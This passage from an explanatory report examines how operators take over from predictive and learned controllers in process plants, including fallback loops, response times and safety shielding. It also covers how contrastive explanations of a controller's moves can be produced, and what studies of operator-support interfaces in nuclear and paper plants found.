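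Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant is already disturbed. Boder writes that operators can revert to manual control during a major disturbance or shutdown, and McCormick, in Hebert's article, says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. Sometimes the controller switches itself off. Two products in Qin and Badgwell's survey did so immediately if a critical measurement failed, and one of them also shut down with a warning if it could not stop a variable from steadily rising or falling, perhaps because of a large disturbance. In these cases the operator takes over a plant whose conditions are already changing, possibly with an important reading missing. A simulation that starts from a steady vessel leaves out the situations where a takeover is most likely.

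### Starting values for the fallback loops

Few plants would freeze every valve. A simple control loop might take over control of the vessel's temperature, and the simulation should then include that loop, its setpoint and internal values.

A PID loop adds up past errors, so its output depends on its history as well as on the present temperature. If something other than the loop has been moving the valve, the loop's stored output may no longer match the valve's real position. For example, if the stored output is 1% too high when the loop takes over from the controller, the valve immediately opens by 1%, and the vessel's temperature moves toward 91 °C until the loop corrects it. The simulation will show this only if it starts with the loop's real stored value.

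Engineers call a handover without such a jump bumpless. The course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describe the usual remedy, a tracking input that keeps the loop's output equal to the valve's actual position while something else controls the valve. In a MathWorks simulation, a PID loop without this input causes a large swing in the measured variable when it takes over from manual control.

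An MPC has the same problem when the operator switches it back on. MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates a controller that runs for 90 time units, gives way to an operator for another 90 and then resumes. If the controller receives the operator's moves throughout, it resumes smoothly. Without them, it keeps calculating as though its own output were reaching the plant. That output climbs to its limit, the state estimate becomes inaccurate, and the plant gets a large jolt when the controller resumes. So a query about a temporary takeover should include the return to automatic control.

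A written fallback helps because engineers can put its rules into a simulation, which they can't do if the operator's response is left unspecified. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that chose cooling actions for Google's data centres every five minutes. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then passed smoothly to the rules and heuristics already in use on site.

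### How long a person needs

If a person takes over, the simulation can represent their response as a delay followed by a move. Suppose the vessel's operator responds to the warmer feed by closing the frozen valve by 1%. The temperature peaks at 89.8 °C if they do this five minutes after the feed changes, 90.3 °C if they do it after ten minutes, and 90.7 °C after twenty. In this model the temperature starts to fall as soon as the valve closes. If the steam took three minutes to have any effect, the operator would have to act within about four minutes instead of seven.

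Designers of alarm systems already make similar calculations. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change, then checks the result by simulating the upset with nobody intervening. At the vessel, the temperature initially rises by 0.2 °C a minute, so a straight-line estimate gives 5 minutes for the last degree, while the full simulation gives 6.9.

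In that time the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. The three upsets they simulated on a column that separates xylene all left far less time, so they concluded that alarms would not be effective safety protection there. The vessel's 90 °C limit may be economic, in which case this guidance would not apply, but 6.9 minutes is still short by comparison. An alarm set at 89.5 °C would sound 2.9 minutes after the feed change, leaving the operator about four minutes.

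The term *Operator Response Time* can be misleading. EEMUA, an industry association, defines it as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required. That is the time available, which the plant determines, and a person may need longer.

Measured human response times usually cover only part of what an operator must do to take over. *ATIM* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicts how long people take to find and check values on the screens of a simulated nuclear control room, with an average error of 3.17 seconds. The participants followed written procedures, so the times don't include working out what has gone wrong. Across the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), car drivers take over from automation in 2.72 seconds on average, although the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Neither set of times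 is a good substitute for the time an operator needs to understand a plant that a controller has been running close to several limits. Without better data, it makes sense to simulate several delays and see which ones keep the plant within its limits.

### Simulating the takeover before every move

Some recent methods continuously simulate a takeover while a learned policy is in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) calls a state recoverable if, after one more move by the policy, a backup controller can return the system within a fixed number of steps to a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The system must also stay within its limits on the way. Because disturbances and measurement noise are random, the method requires the recovery to succeed with a high probability that the designer chooses.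 If the state passes this test, the policy makes its move. Otherwise, the backup acts.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. Suppose the vessel is at 89 °C and the warmer feed has just arrived. If an automatic backup closes the valve by 1% one minute later, the temperature peaks at 89.2 °C. If the backup is a person who needs ten minutes to make the same change, the temperature passes 90 °C.

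Goodall's method learns a model of the system from data, and the model gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. The safety guarantee requires a backup controller and a region in which that controller is already known to be safe. For general nonlinear systems, the computation needed to find such a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Goodall uses simple linear backups, for which less demanding methods exist. The method was tested on simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, that are much simpler than running a refinery.

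*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) uses a related check that adds a run of the backup controller to the end of the planned moves. The check needs only an ordinary forward simulation over a limited period, which a what-if tool could also provide. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts from a trusted fallback controller and determines at each step whether to let a learned policy act in its place, to improve performance without losing the fallback's guarantee of reaching its goal.

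The backup in all three methods is software that can act at the next step. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that this kind of protection needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. Designers also have to show separately that the response is fast enough for the physical hazard, which is much harder when the backup is a human.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested a what-if tool on a larger process, the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant. A language model used the tool in the operator's role. The model could change setpoints, switch on prepared protective controls or start predefined procedures, while simple control loops kept moving the valves. Each accepted action took effect three minutes after the decision.

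The tool includes the control loops in its simulation, so it specifies who controls the plant after the move. It assumes the disturbance stays at the last value inferred from the measurements. For most types of proposed action, a separate check simulates six hours with the action and six hours without it, and rejects the action if only the run with it ends in a shutdown.

With the simple loops alone, the plant shut down in 15 of 39 runs. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, there were no shutdowns. The simulated check contributed little to this result, since it never rejected an action in those runs, and Alhazmi got the same 39 successes after removing it. The language model could consult the what-if tool both with and without the check. A fixed table of alarm responses also kept the plant running in every case, although it was much worse at identifying the faults.

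Across four versions of the system, 3 of 156 runs ended in a shutdown. In two of them, the simulation had rated as safe some actions that later contributed to the shutdown, because it did not have the true disturbance. One of these runs needed no intervention, but the language model GLM-5.2 mistook a passing change in feed composition for a more serious fault and made a series of changes, each of which passed the check. A vessel drained to its low-level limit after 16.5 hours, but the check simulated only six hours for each action. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole sequence of actions as it develops.

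## Why this move rather than that one

An operator who asks why the controller is opening the steam valve by 4.5% usually has another move in mind, such as opening it by 2%. The full question is "why this move rather than that one?", and an answer to it is called a contrastive explanation. Philosophers call what happened (here, the 4.5% move) the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind (the 2% move) the foil.

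Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people explain an event by giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and only some help a particular person asking why it happened. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

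Lipton proposes that the explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't invite him too. His wish to be among good friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

The reason the controller chose +4.5% depends on which alternative the operator asks about. It chose +4.5% over +2% because the extra heat earns money, and both moves keep the vessel's temperature within its limit. A move of +6% would earn even more, but the controller didn't choose it because it would push the temperature past the limit.

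*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this work to AI researchers, along with psychological findings that people pick out causes by comparing two cases. In Miller's formal definition, which *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates, the foil can also be something that actually happened. For example, an operator might ask why the controller opened the valve by 4.5% today but by 2% yesterday. The answer must then be something that changed overnight, such as a raised limit.

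Some evidence suggests that people ask about plans this way. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people computer-generated plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. They classed about 90% as contrastive questions about a particular decision. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included some action, with leaving it out as the only alternative. The participants weren't plant operators, but Krarup and colleagues mention an automated drilling project in which users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, then asked about particular actions once they knew and trusted the model.

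### Three answers to one question

When an operator asks why the controller chose one move rather than a specific alternative, a tool can answer in three ways. It can simulate both moves and compare their consequences. It can work out how the alternative would do worse on the controller's objective or which limit it would break. Or it can look for conditions in which the controller would have chosen the alternative.

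Suppose that each extra degree in the vessel earns €10 an hour. The controller still aims for 1 °C below the limit. The answers for three alternatives to the +4.5% move are:

| Alternative | Consequences | Reasons | The controller would choose it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve alone | Stays at 80 °C instead of rising to 89 °C | Forgoes €90 an hour | the limit were 81 °C |
| Open by 2% | Settles at 84 °C instead of 89 °C | Forgoes €50 an hour | the limit were 85 °C |
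| Open by 6% | Passes 90 °C after 18 minutes and settles at 92 °C | Breaks the limit by 2 °C | the limit were 93 °C |

People easily confuse these answers. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath et al., 2020), for instance, puts "why not a different outcome?" and "what if the information were different?" into one class. For an operator these are separate questions, because the first is about the move and the second is about the plant or the controller's settings.

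### Comparing consequences

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) developed an early method of this kind for learned policies. They tested it on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

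The method turns the question into a second policy. A learned policy of this type has a value for each action in each state, which estimates the reward that will follow. The method adds a bonus to the actions the user named:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q_learned(s, a) + Q_user(s, a).

Here s is the state and a is the action. The bonus is meant to be just large enough that the second policy chooses the user's actions. It shrinks as the simulation moves away from the present state, in proportion to e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from that state and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. So the second policy starts with the actions the user asked about and gradually returns to the behavior the agent learned.

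A model of the environment then simulates both policies. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states and results into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

Because the bonus fades, a long simulation of the +2% policy shows little difference at the vessel, as with an override that the controller soon undoes. Translating the results into words can also hide differences. If the only category is "within the limit", 84 °C and 89 °C get the same label and the list of differences is empty. To show the difference, someone would have to define a category such as "less than 3 °C from the limit" in advance.

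Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more to understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that gave plenty of information and covered the whole policy rather than the next action. The study surveyed preferences, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the agent better. The researchers also suspect that explanations of one action seemed trivial because the best next step in the grid was usually obvious, though in a refinery it often isn't.

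Later tools such as TalkToAgent, discussed in the previous section, also simulate both courses of action, but they hold the user's move for a stated period. This makes it clearer what the comparison covers.

Comparing the consequences of two moves doesn't show which one the controller ranks higher. An operator who sees 84 °C next to 89 °C may well think 84 °C is the better result. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022), a survey of the field, lists methods that contrast outcomes separately from methods that contrast objectives. The second group is needed here.

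### Forcing the alternative into the optimiser

An MPC already contains a statement of what it prefers, namely the cost J that it minimises. To find out why it rejected an alternative, an engineer can add the alternative as a constraint and solve the problem again from the same state. The difference between the two results is

loss = J(alternative) − J(chosen).

If J counts earnings as negative cost, measured from the vessel's present 80 °C, it is −€90 an hour for the controller's move and −€40 an hour for the +2% move, so the loss from choosing the +2% move is €50 an hour.

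That figure applies once the vessel has settled. Because the temperature takes time to rise, the operator's move loses only about €42 in the first hour. The loss also depends on how long the alternative lasts. If the operator holds the valve at +2% for 30 minutes and the controller then resumes, the total loss is about €25. If the controller resumes after one minute, the loss is less than €1. A tool that forces only the first move and lets the optimiser choose the rest will therefore report that almost any alternative costs almost nothing.

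Forcing the +6% move is harder to interpret. The solver reports that no solution exists if the temperature limit is hard, but can exceed a soft limit at a penalty. Suppose the penalty is €100 an hour for each degree above the 89 °C target. The +6% move ends 3 °C above the target, so the penalty is €300 an hour. The extra heat earns €30 an hour more than the controller's move, so the formula gives a net loss of €270 an hour. Nobody would lose that money, because an engineer chose the penalty to keep the controller away from the limit. A useful answer would give the €30 gain and the limit violation separately.

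Krarup and colleagues use forced re-solving in automated planning, where software looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their tool translates the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, runs the same planner again and displays the new plan beside the original. The user doesn't need a complete plan, because the planner fills in whatever the question doesn't specify. The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a similar tool for hybrid domains that also shows the two plans visually.

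The approach assumes that the user and the planner agree on which actions are available, what they do, and what the goal is. It works best when they disagree about preferences or constraints. If an operator prefers +2% because the valve tends to stick when it opens further, and the model doesn't include this sticking, solving again can't reveal the disagreement.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

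Some optimisation problems include choices that must be whole numbers, such as whether a pump is on or off. These are integer programs, or mixed-integer programs if they also have continuous variables, and they can take a long time to solve again. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) avoid solving the problem a second time in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*.

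They note that an alternative forced into such a problem can be impossible, worse than the original solution, or equally good. Their method adds the alternative to the problem and requires the result to be at least as good as the original optimum. If the alternative is impossible or worse, these requirements contradict one another. The software then looks for a set of conflicting requirements in which removing any one would end the conflict, and this set is the reason the alternative was not chosen.

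In one example, a project with 30 activities takes at least 43 time units, and a user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The method adds two requirements, that activity 24 finish before time 41 and that the project finish by time 43. It then extracts the rules about resources and the order of work that make the two incompatible.

At the vessel, the requirements are that each percent of valve adds 2 °C, that each degree earns €10, that the temperature stays at or below 89 °C, and that earnings are at least €90 an hour. If the operator asks about +2%, the conflict involves only the valve's effect, the value of heat and the earnings requirement. For +6%, it involves only the valve's effect and the temperature limit. The method gives a different reason for each foil, as Lipton's account requires.

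A larger problem can have a huge number of such conflicting sets, and different sets give different explanations. Lipton left open the related question of what an explanation should include when fact and foil differ in several ways. Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest set, which is easier to read but may not be the one an operator would find most relevant.

They also deliberately leave out the size of the loss, because research on human explanation suggests that people prefer causes to numbers. That may suit a student asking about a timetable, but an operator who has to weigh €50 an hour against 5 °C of extra margin needs the number as well.

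The same group has since added a language model to put the reasons into words. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model on its own may wrongly call a user's alternative impossible, or say vaguely that some constraint prevents it. In their system, the solver finds the conflicting constraints, the software arranges them in a graph, and the language model only writes the explanation. On project schedules and university degree plans, the system gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors than the language model did without the graph. In most cases, producing an explanation also took less time than solving the original problem. Neither test involved a running plant, where the answer can go out of date at the next control cycle.

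In *Towards Explainable Optimization of Production System Configurations*, Kovács, Szádoczki and Karnok (2025) let users ask a series of "why not" questions about the output of software that designs production systems. When a request is impossible, their procedure searches for all possible explanations rather than just one. They tried it on a sample problem with 17 tasks and 13 resources.

### Evidence from constraint multipliers

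When an optimiser solves a problem with constraints, it can also return a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the cost would fall if that constraint were relaxed slightly. The vessel's temperature limit, for example, has a multiplier of €10 an hour per degree. A constraint that doesn't affect the solution has a multiplier of zero.

A multiplier applies only to small changes. If the steam valve could open by no more than 6%, the vessel could never get hotter than 92 °C. Raising the limit beyond 93 °C would then earn nothing, even though the multiplier at 90 °C was €10.

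*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) uses multipliers to explain an MPC's moves. It finds the constraint with the largest multiplier relative to a threshold, then solves the control problem again without that constraint. If the move changes and the plant would then break the limit, the method treats the constraint as the cause. It also uses a map of physical relationships, such as "ventilation lowers temperature", and searches past data statistically for delayed effects. A language model writes up the result.

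One example is a greenhouse controller that turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, a general method that attributes a decision to its current inputs, attributes this one to the cold inside and outside. The new method explains that without heating, the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18 °C, because the forecast is for 5 °C outside and no sun. This is a much better explanation for a predictive controller, which often acts because of a limit that the plant won't reach for hours.

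The measured results are less convincing. Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched reference answers from people. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478 and LIME scored 0.311. On the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, the scores were closer, at 0.406 and 0.356. Removing the multipliers lowered the chemical plant's score only to 0.391, and removing the statistical search raised it slightly.

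The paper reports that adjusting the multiplier thresholds for each plant raised the score to 0.880 for the chemical plant and from 0.394 to 0.894 for a building's heating and cooling. But it also states that the building lost at most 1% from using the greenhouse's thresholds. These statements conflict, so the higher scores need confirmation. Experts rated the explanations 3.08 out of 5 for usefulness and agreed little with one another. Naagarajan and colleagues leave tests of operators' decisions to future work.

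The method also ignores the foil, the alternative move the operator is asking about. It considers possible reasons in a fixed order, with constraints first and economics fourth, and stops at the first one that the evidence supports. At the vessel, the temperature limit has a positive multiplier, and without the limit the controller would open the valve further and pass 89 °C. The method would therefore name the limit as the main reason for the move. This answers "why not 6%?" well, but it is the wrong answer to "why not 2%?" because the limit is no reason to add heat.

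Multipliers and re-solving both require access to the controller's optimisation problem, but a learned policy has no such problem to re-solve. The closest equivalent is to simulate both moves and compare their rewards, using the reward function used to train the policy.

### Changing the situation

The last kind of answer gives the conditions under which the controller, with its rule unchanged, would have chosen the other move. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the general question as how to change an input so that the system makes another decision. For example, someone whose loan application was refused by a bank's software may want to know what to change in it.

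Lipton discusses why it is awkward to ask what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. There are usually many possible answers. If a runner had not won a race, the cause might have been less training, a stronger rival or a fall. Methods for controllers and optimisers deal with this by searching for the smallest change that would have led to the other outcome.

Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, apply the idea to software that decides how much each power station should generate. They solve the problem

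minimise ‖Ω − Ω₀‖₁, subject to x*(Ω) being in X.

Ω₀ stands for the actual conditions and Ω for the altered ones. The expression to be minimised adds up the sizes of all the changes. x*(Ω) is the optimiser's decision under the altered conditions, and X is the set of decisions the user expected. The search is slow for large problems because each candidate set of conditions requires another optimisation to find its optimal decision. Fritz and Bukhsh found that data from previously solved cases can speed up the search considerably.

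In their small example, five generators supply a network with limited line capacity. The cheapest generator produces only 233.8 of its possible 500 megawatts, and the user asks why it isn't producing at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one point had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. The extra demand relieves one of the congested lines and so lets the cheapest generator produce more, which is hard to guess.

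The line it relieves doesn't have the largest multiplier. The largest multiplier shows where a little extra capacity would save the most money, not what prevented the decision the user expected. An explanation that always names the constraint with the largest multiplier would have pointed this user to the wrong line.

The answer also depends on which conditions the user allows to change. Fritz and Bukhsh vary only demand, though they could have chosen the generators' prices. At the vessel, the controller would choose +2% if the limit were 85 °C instead of 90 °C, if a warmer feed were adding 5 °C, or if the limit were 87.5 °C and the feed were adding 2.5 °C. Each of these changes totals 5 °C, so none is the smallest. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) points out that this is a general weakness, because it isn't clear which of several valid answers the user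 should see, or how many.

Sometimes no allowed change would make the controller choose the alternative move. Suppose only the value of heat may change. If that value is positive, the controller opens the valve by 4.5%. If it is zero, all allowed moves are equally good, and if it is negative, the controller closes the valve as far as it can. No value makes +2% the single best move, because the best solution of a linear program jumps from one extreme to another as the value changes.

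*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding a state in which a learned policy would act differently. The tests used a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where the policy decides how many bikes to move and where. One method learns from recorded data to generate such states. After about 16 hours of training, it took less than a millisecond per answer, but 18% of its answers were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three methods search through states the system could reach. All their answers were possible, but each took 35 to 191 seconds.

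Two of the search methods suit different moments in a control room. One searches forward from the present for events that would change the policy's decision, and the other searches back for what would have had to happen differently. In the test, a search succeeded if it found a way to get any other action from the policy. Finding a way to get the particular action an operator has in mind may be harder. The vessel's temperature would complete more than a quarter of its change in 191 seconds.

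*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) deals with actions that can take any value, such as how far to open a valve. Despite the similar name, its method keeps the starting situation and changes the actions. It looks for a sequence close to the original that earns a higher reward, such as slightly different insulin doses that would have controlled a patient's blood sugar better. This could help an operator review a shift, but it doesn't show when the controller would have agreed with the operator.

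It would also give the operator little information about the vessel. By the model's measure, no move within the limit is better than +4.5%. The nearest move that improves on the operator's +2% is an opening barely above 2%, since every bit of extra heat adds some reward. Dong and colleagues weigh the gain in reward against the distance from the original actions. In a case as simple as the vessel, the weight on distance then determines whether the answer stays at 2% or goes all the way to 4.5%.

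### With a few minutes to decide

An operator who has to act soon gets the most from a comparison of consequences. It shows that +6% would pass the limit after 18 minutes and that +2% never would. The operator can use it without knowing or sharing the controller's aims.

The controller's reasons help the operator decide whether the disagreement is worth pursuing. If the only reason for the extra heat is €50 an hour, and the operator doubts the thermometer, giving up the money for an hour is an easy decision. If the reason is a limit on another unit that the operator hadn't considered, the operator may prefer to leave the controller alone.

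A changed situation is useful if it involves something the operator can adjust or check. For example, the operator can enter the 85 °C limit as a clamp. Perhaps nobody in the control room can warm the feed by the right amount, but if the controller would choose +2% with a warmer feed, and the operator has just heard that the feed is warmer, the feed reading needs checking. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that unrealistic suggestions waste people's time and reduce their trust in the system.

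An unsafe alternative poses a more serious risk. "The controller would open the valve by 6% if the limit were 93 °C" may be a correct statement about the controller, but a hurried reader could take it as a suggestion to raise the limit. A tool can prevent this by not letting the search change safety limits.

### When the tool assumes the wrong alternative

Krarup and colleagues retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

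A what-if tool can make the same mistake. Siang and O'Connor report that plant staff ask, "Why is the LP cutting feed rate?" The question leaves out the alternative the person has in mind, which might be no cut, a smaller cut, a later one or a cut somewhere else.

Suppose the vessel's operator asks why the controller is opening the steam valve, and the tool compares that move with leaving the valve where it is. It reports that leaving the valve alone would forgo €90 an hour. But the operator only wanted to open the valve in two equal steps, ten minutes apart, which would have a one-time cost of €7.50. The operator may drop a sensible idea because the tool priced a different one.

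The error is easiest to notice in a comparison of consequences, where a flat line at 80 °C shows that the simulated valve never moved. A single sum of money doesn't show this. With a changed situation, the operator might even act on the error. The controller would leave the valve alone at a limit of 81 °C, so an operator who wanted +2% and entered that limit would get no heating.

Even when the operator names an alternative, it can be the wrong one. If the controller also runs a feed heater, the optimiser can make up the missing heat there, as it can after an override. The reported loss is then only the difference in cost between the two sources of heat. An operator who wanted a cooler vessel would conclude that the extra margin costs almost nothing, although the plan provides no extra margin. To test a cooler vessel, the operator would need to enter a temperature of 84 °C as the alternative.

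Showing the full alternative plan next to the loss makes such misunderstandings easier to catch, and the operator can correct them through the repeated questioning that Krarup and colleagues built into their tool. An operator who sees the heater come on can add "and leave the heater where it is" and solve again. Krarup and colleagues accept that users may still be convinced afterwards that their own plan is better.

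## Interfaces tried with operators

Utilities such as SA Water use what-if tools in their control rooms, but the evidence that these help comes mostly from the utilities and the software makers. Researchers who have tested tools with working operators have mostly studied other kinds of software, which recommend actions, diagnose faults or find similar past days. Operators in these tests could not enter a move of their own and see its predicted effect, except possibly with an early display for MPCs. The tests still show how operators read such screens and what worries them.

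### Seeing what the controller is doing

The possible exception is the MPC Elucidator. In *The MPC elucidator* (2002), Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues analysed how operators work with these controllers and then designed a new display. They found that the existing screens, tables of numbers spread over several pages, gave operators poor support for monitoring, diagnosing and adjusting the controller.

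Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce some of those tables. The page for a single refinery temperature has about thirty entries, including the present value, the predicted value, the limits and many tuning numbers. Another page is a grid of gains with 15 controlled variables down the side and 11 other variables across the top. An operator who wanted to know why a valve was moving had to piece the answer together from pages like these.

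In the new design, each variable has a small graphic. It shows the present value against the operator's and the engineers' limits, and whether the controller is raising the variable, lowering it or holding it at a setpoint. If someone had clamped the vessel at 85 °C, the operator's limit would appear 5 °C below the engineers' 90 °C, so a forgotten clamp would be easy to spot. An overview page adds trends and alerts.

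The slides also list "what-if" under supporting interaction, next to a log and a record of performance over time. So the Elucidator probably offered some way to try a change, or was meant to, but the slides don't describe how this worked. The abstract of the 2002 paper doesn't mention it. The abstract describes the analysis of the old screens and the design that followed, but doesn't report any test of the new display with operators. Its conclusion that good design can improve understanding of the controller is plausible, but finding faults in the old screens doesn't show that the new ones work.

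Industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that companies had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected. Two decades later, commercial packages still had many of the problems it addressed. Control engineers have built their own elaborate spreadsheets, some of which simulate the controller's linear program, so some what-if calculation already happens in industry, though not on the operators' screens.

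### Advice during a reactor fault

Nuclear plant operators sometimes have little time to deal with a leak before they must shut down the reactor. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) to help them find and contain such faults earlier.

*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version. Its screen shows a diagram of pipes and valves, 16 small trend charts that change colour at warning and alarm levels, and the plant's written procedures with live readings inside the steps. When the software detects a fault, it highlights the suspect equipment in green, displays the likely cause and offers a button that opens the matching procedure. It also shows a countdown, which the designers call a shot clock, to when the fault would require a shutdown or another safety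 action.

The countdown is a plain forecast, because it assumes no new move by the operator. Suppose the vessel is at 89 °C with its valve frozen when the warmer feed arrives. A shot clock would show 6.9 minutes to the 90 °C limit. A what-if version would add that the vessel never reaches the limit if the operator closes the valve by 1% within five minutes. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues at the laboratory name "what-if prediction aids" as future work in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (2015). But their accounts of the later operator tests describe no what-if trial, so the crews tested a system for diagnosis and recommendation.

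Three licensed operators and an instructor saw the 2014 version and were impressed. One of its messages gave a 99.9% probability of a leak in a particular loop. That number deserves little weight, because the first prototype only simulated its connection to the diagnosis software. When the laboratory later connected real diagnosis software, the results were less definite.

The main tests took place in a full-scale simulator of the crews' own control room. Two licensed three-person crews took part in August 2016, and a third crew from the same plant took part a year later (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017, *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*).

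The first two crews dealt with a fault in the system that cleans and replenishes the reactor's coolant. A temperature controller failed and cut the flow of cooling water to a heat exchanger. The coolant being drawn off for cleaning became too hot, and two valves closed automatically. Each crew handled the fault on the existing analogue boards, on boards with ordinary digital displays, and on boards with COSS.

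Ulrich and colleagues considered performance figures from so few people to be of limited validity, and relied instead on a structured discussion after each run, led by an independent consultant. The figures would have been hard to compare across boards anyway, because each crew met much the same fault on every board, so practice could have helped, and the failure unfolded slightly differently on the boards with COSS. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* (Vilim, Grelle and colleagues, 2017) describes the study as an assessment of crew performance, which is a stronger description than the fuller report by Ulrich and colleagues supports.

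In the discussions, operators said they liked having live readings and trends inside the procedure steps. They didn't want the software to act without their permission, and they wanted to see how it reached a diagnosis so they could check it. When they used the procedures at the boards rather than at the supervisor's desk, they worried about focusing on the procedure and missing the rest of the plant. They also warned that too many trend charts would lead to "death by information."

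The third crew worked with the live diagnosis software. In one scenario, a small leak opened in the line that draws water off for cleaning. The software detected it within 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. But the software could only narrow the location to a stretch of the line, and it couldn't distinguish a break from a blockage. In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too little to trigger any alarm. The software detected the leak within seconds, and the crew confirmed it from the pressure readings within two minutes.

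These times are promising, but they compare the software (18 seconds) with an alarm (26 minutes). A crew watching the flow might have noticed the leak well before the alarm, and the report gives no time for a crew without the software.

The operators also thought the highlighting might direct attention to the wrong thing in the leak scenario, where the reading that mattered was the reduced flow. More generally, a wrong diagnosis could lead them away from the real cause. A what-if tool has a similar weakness if its simulation starts from a wrong diagnosis. At the vessel, the operator would be studying the effect of a colder feed when the real problem was a drifting thermometer.

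For the turbine controls, the laboratory tried a simpler display that marks the faulty component and describes the problem, but leaves the diagnosis and response to the operator. The researchers had not built a detailed diagnostic model for it, so the sessions used a few prepared scenarios. In one, the display warns the operator about an action that doesn't match the procedure. This is close to testing a move, but the display compares the action with a written rule instead of simulating its effects.

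### Looking for a similar day

Paper mills cook wood to remove lignin, the substance that binds its fibres. The Kappa value measures how much lignin is left in the pulp. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues studied a process in which the ideal Kappa value is 30, with some tolerance on either side.

The researchers began by interviewing and observing ten operators at two Swedish plants. When a value drifts, these operators plot related variables for up to the past eight hours. If that doesn't reveal the cause, they look back weeks, months or a year for a similar situation, to see what somebody did then and whether it worked.

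The prototype supports this habit. A trained network forecasts the Kappa value, and the screen shows the forecast as a red line against a green band that marks the target range. The design lets the operator choose this range, which was 27 to 32 in the tested version. The software then finds the five most similar past episodes in which Kappa was inside the band. Clicking on an episode opens a bar chart of how much weight the network gave each sensor then and gives it now. The operator can also plot past and present readings together in a separate panel.

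Zhang and colleagues call these episodes counterfactual explanations, but the tool retrieves days that went well instead of simulating a move, and the operator has to work out which difference made those days go well. The term usually means the smallest change that would bring today's forecast into the range, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool doesn't look for that.

A past episode could mislead the operator of the vessel. Suppose the operator wants 84 °C, and the tool finds a day when the temperature rose from 80 °C to 84 °C after someone opened the valve by 1%, but a warmer feed supplied 2 °C of that rise. With an ordinary feed today, the same move would take the vessel only to 82 °C. Unlike a simulation, the past episode records what the plant really did, but the operator can't rerun it with a different feed.

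Five operators from one mill tried the prototype in February 2024. They explored it for a few minutes, answered questions about what the charts showed, investigated a sample problem and filled in a survey. Four of the five gave six out of seven for understanding the past episodes, and all five gave six for the sensor weights. Four said the two kinds of explanation together helped them most to understand the forecast. When asked what helped them find an adjustment, three chose the past episodes alone and one chose both.

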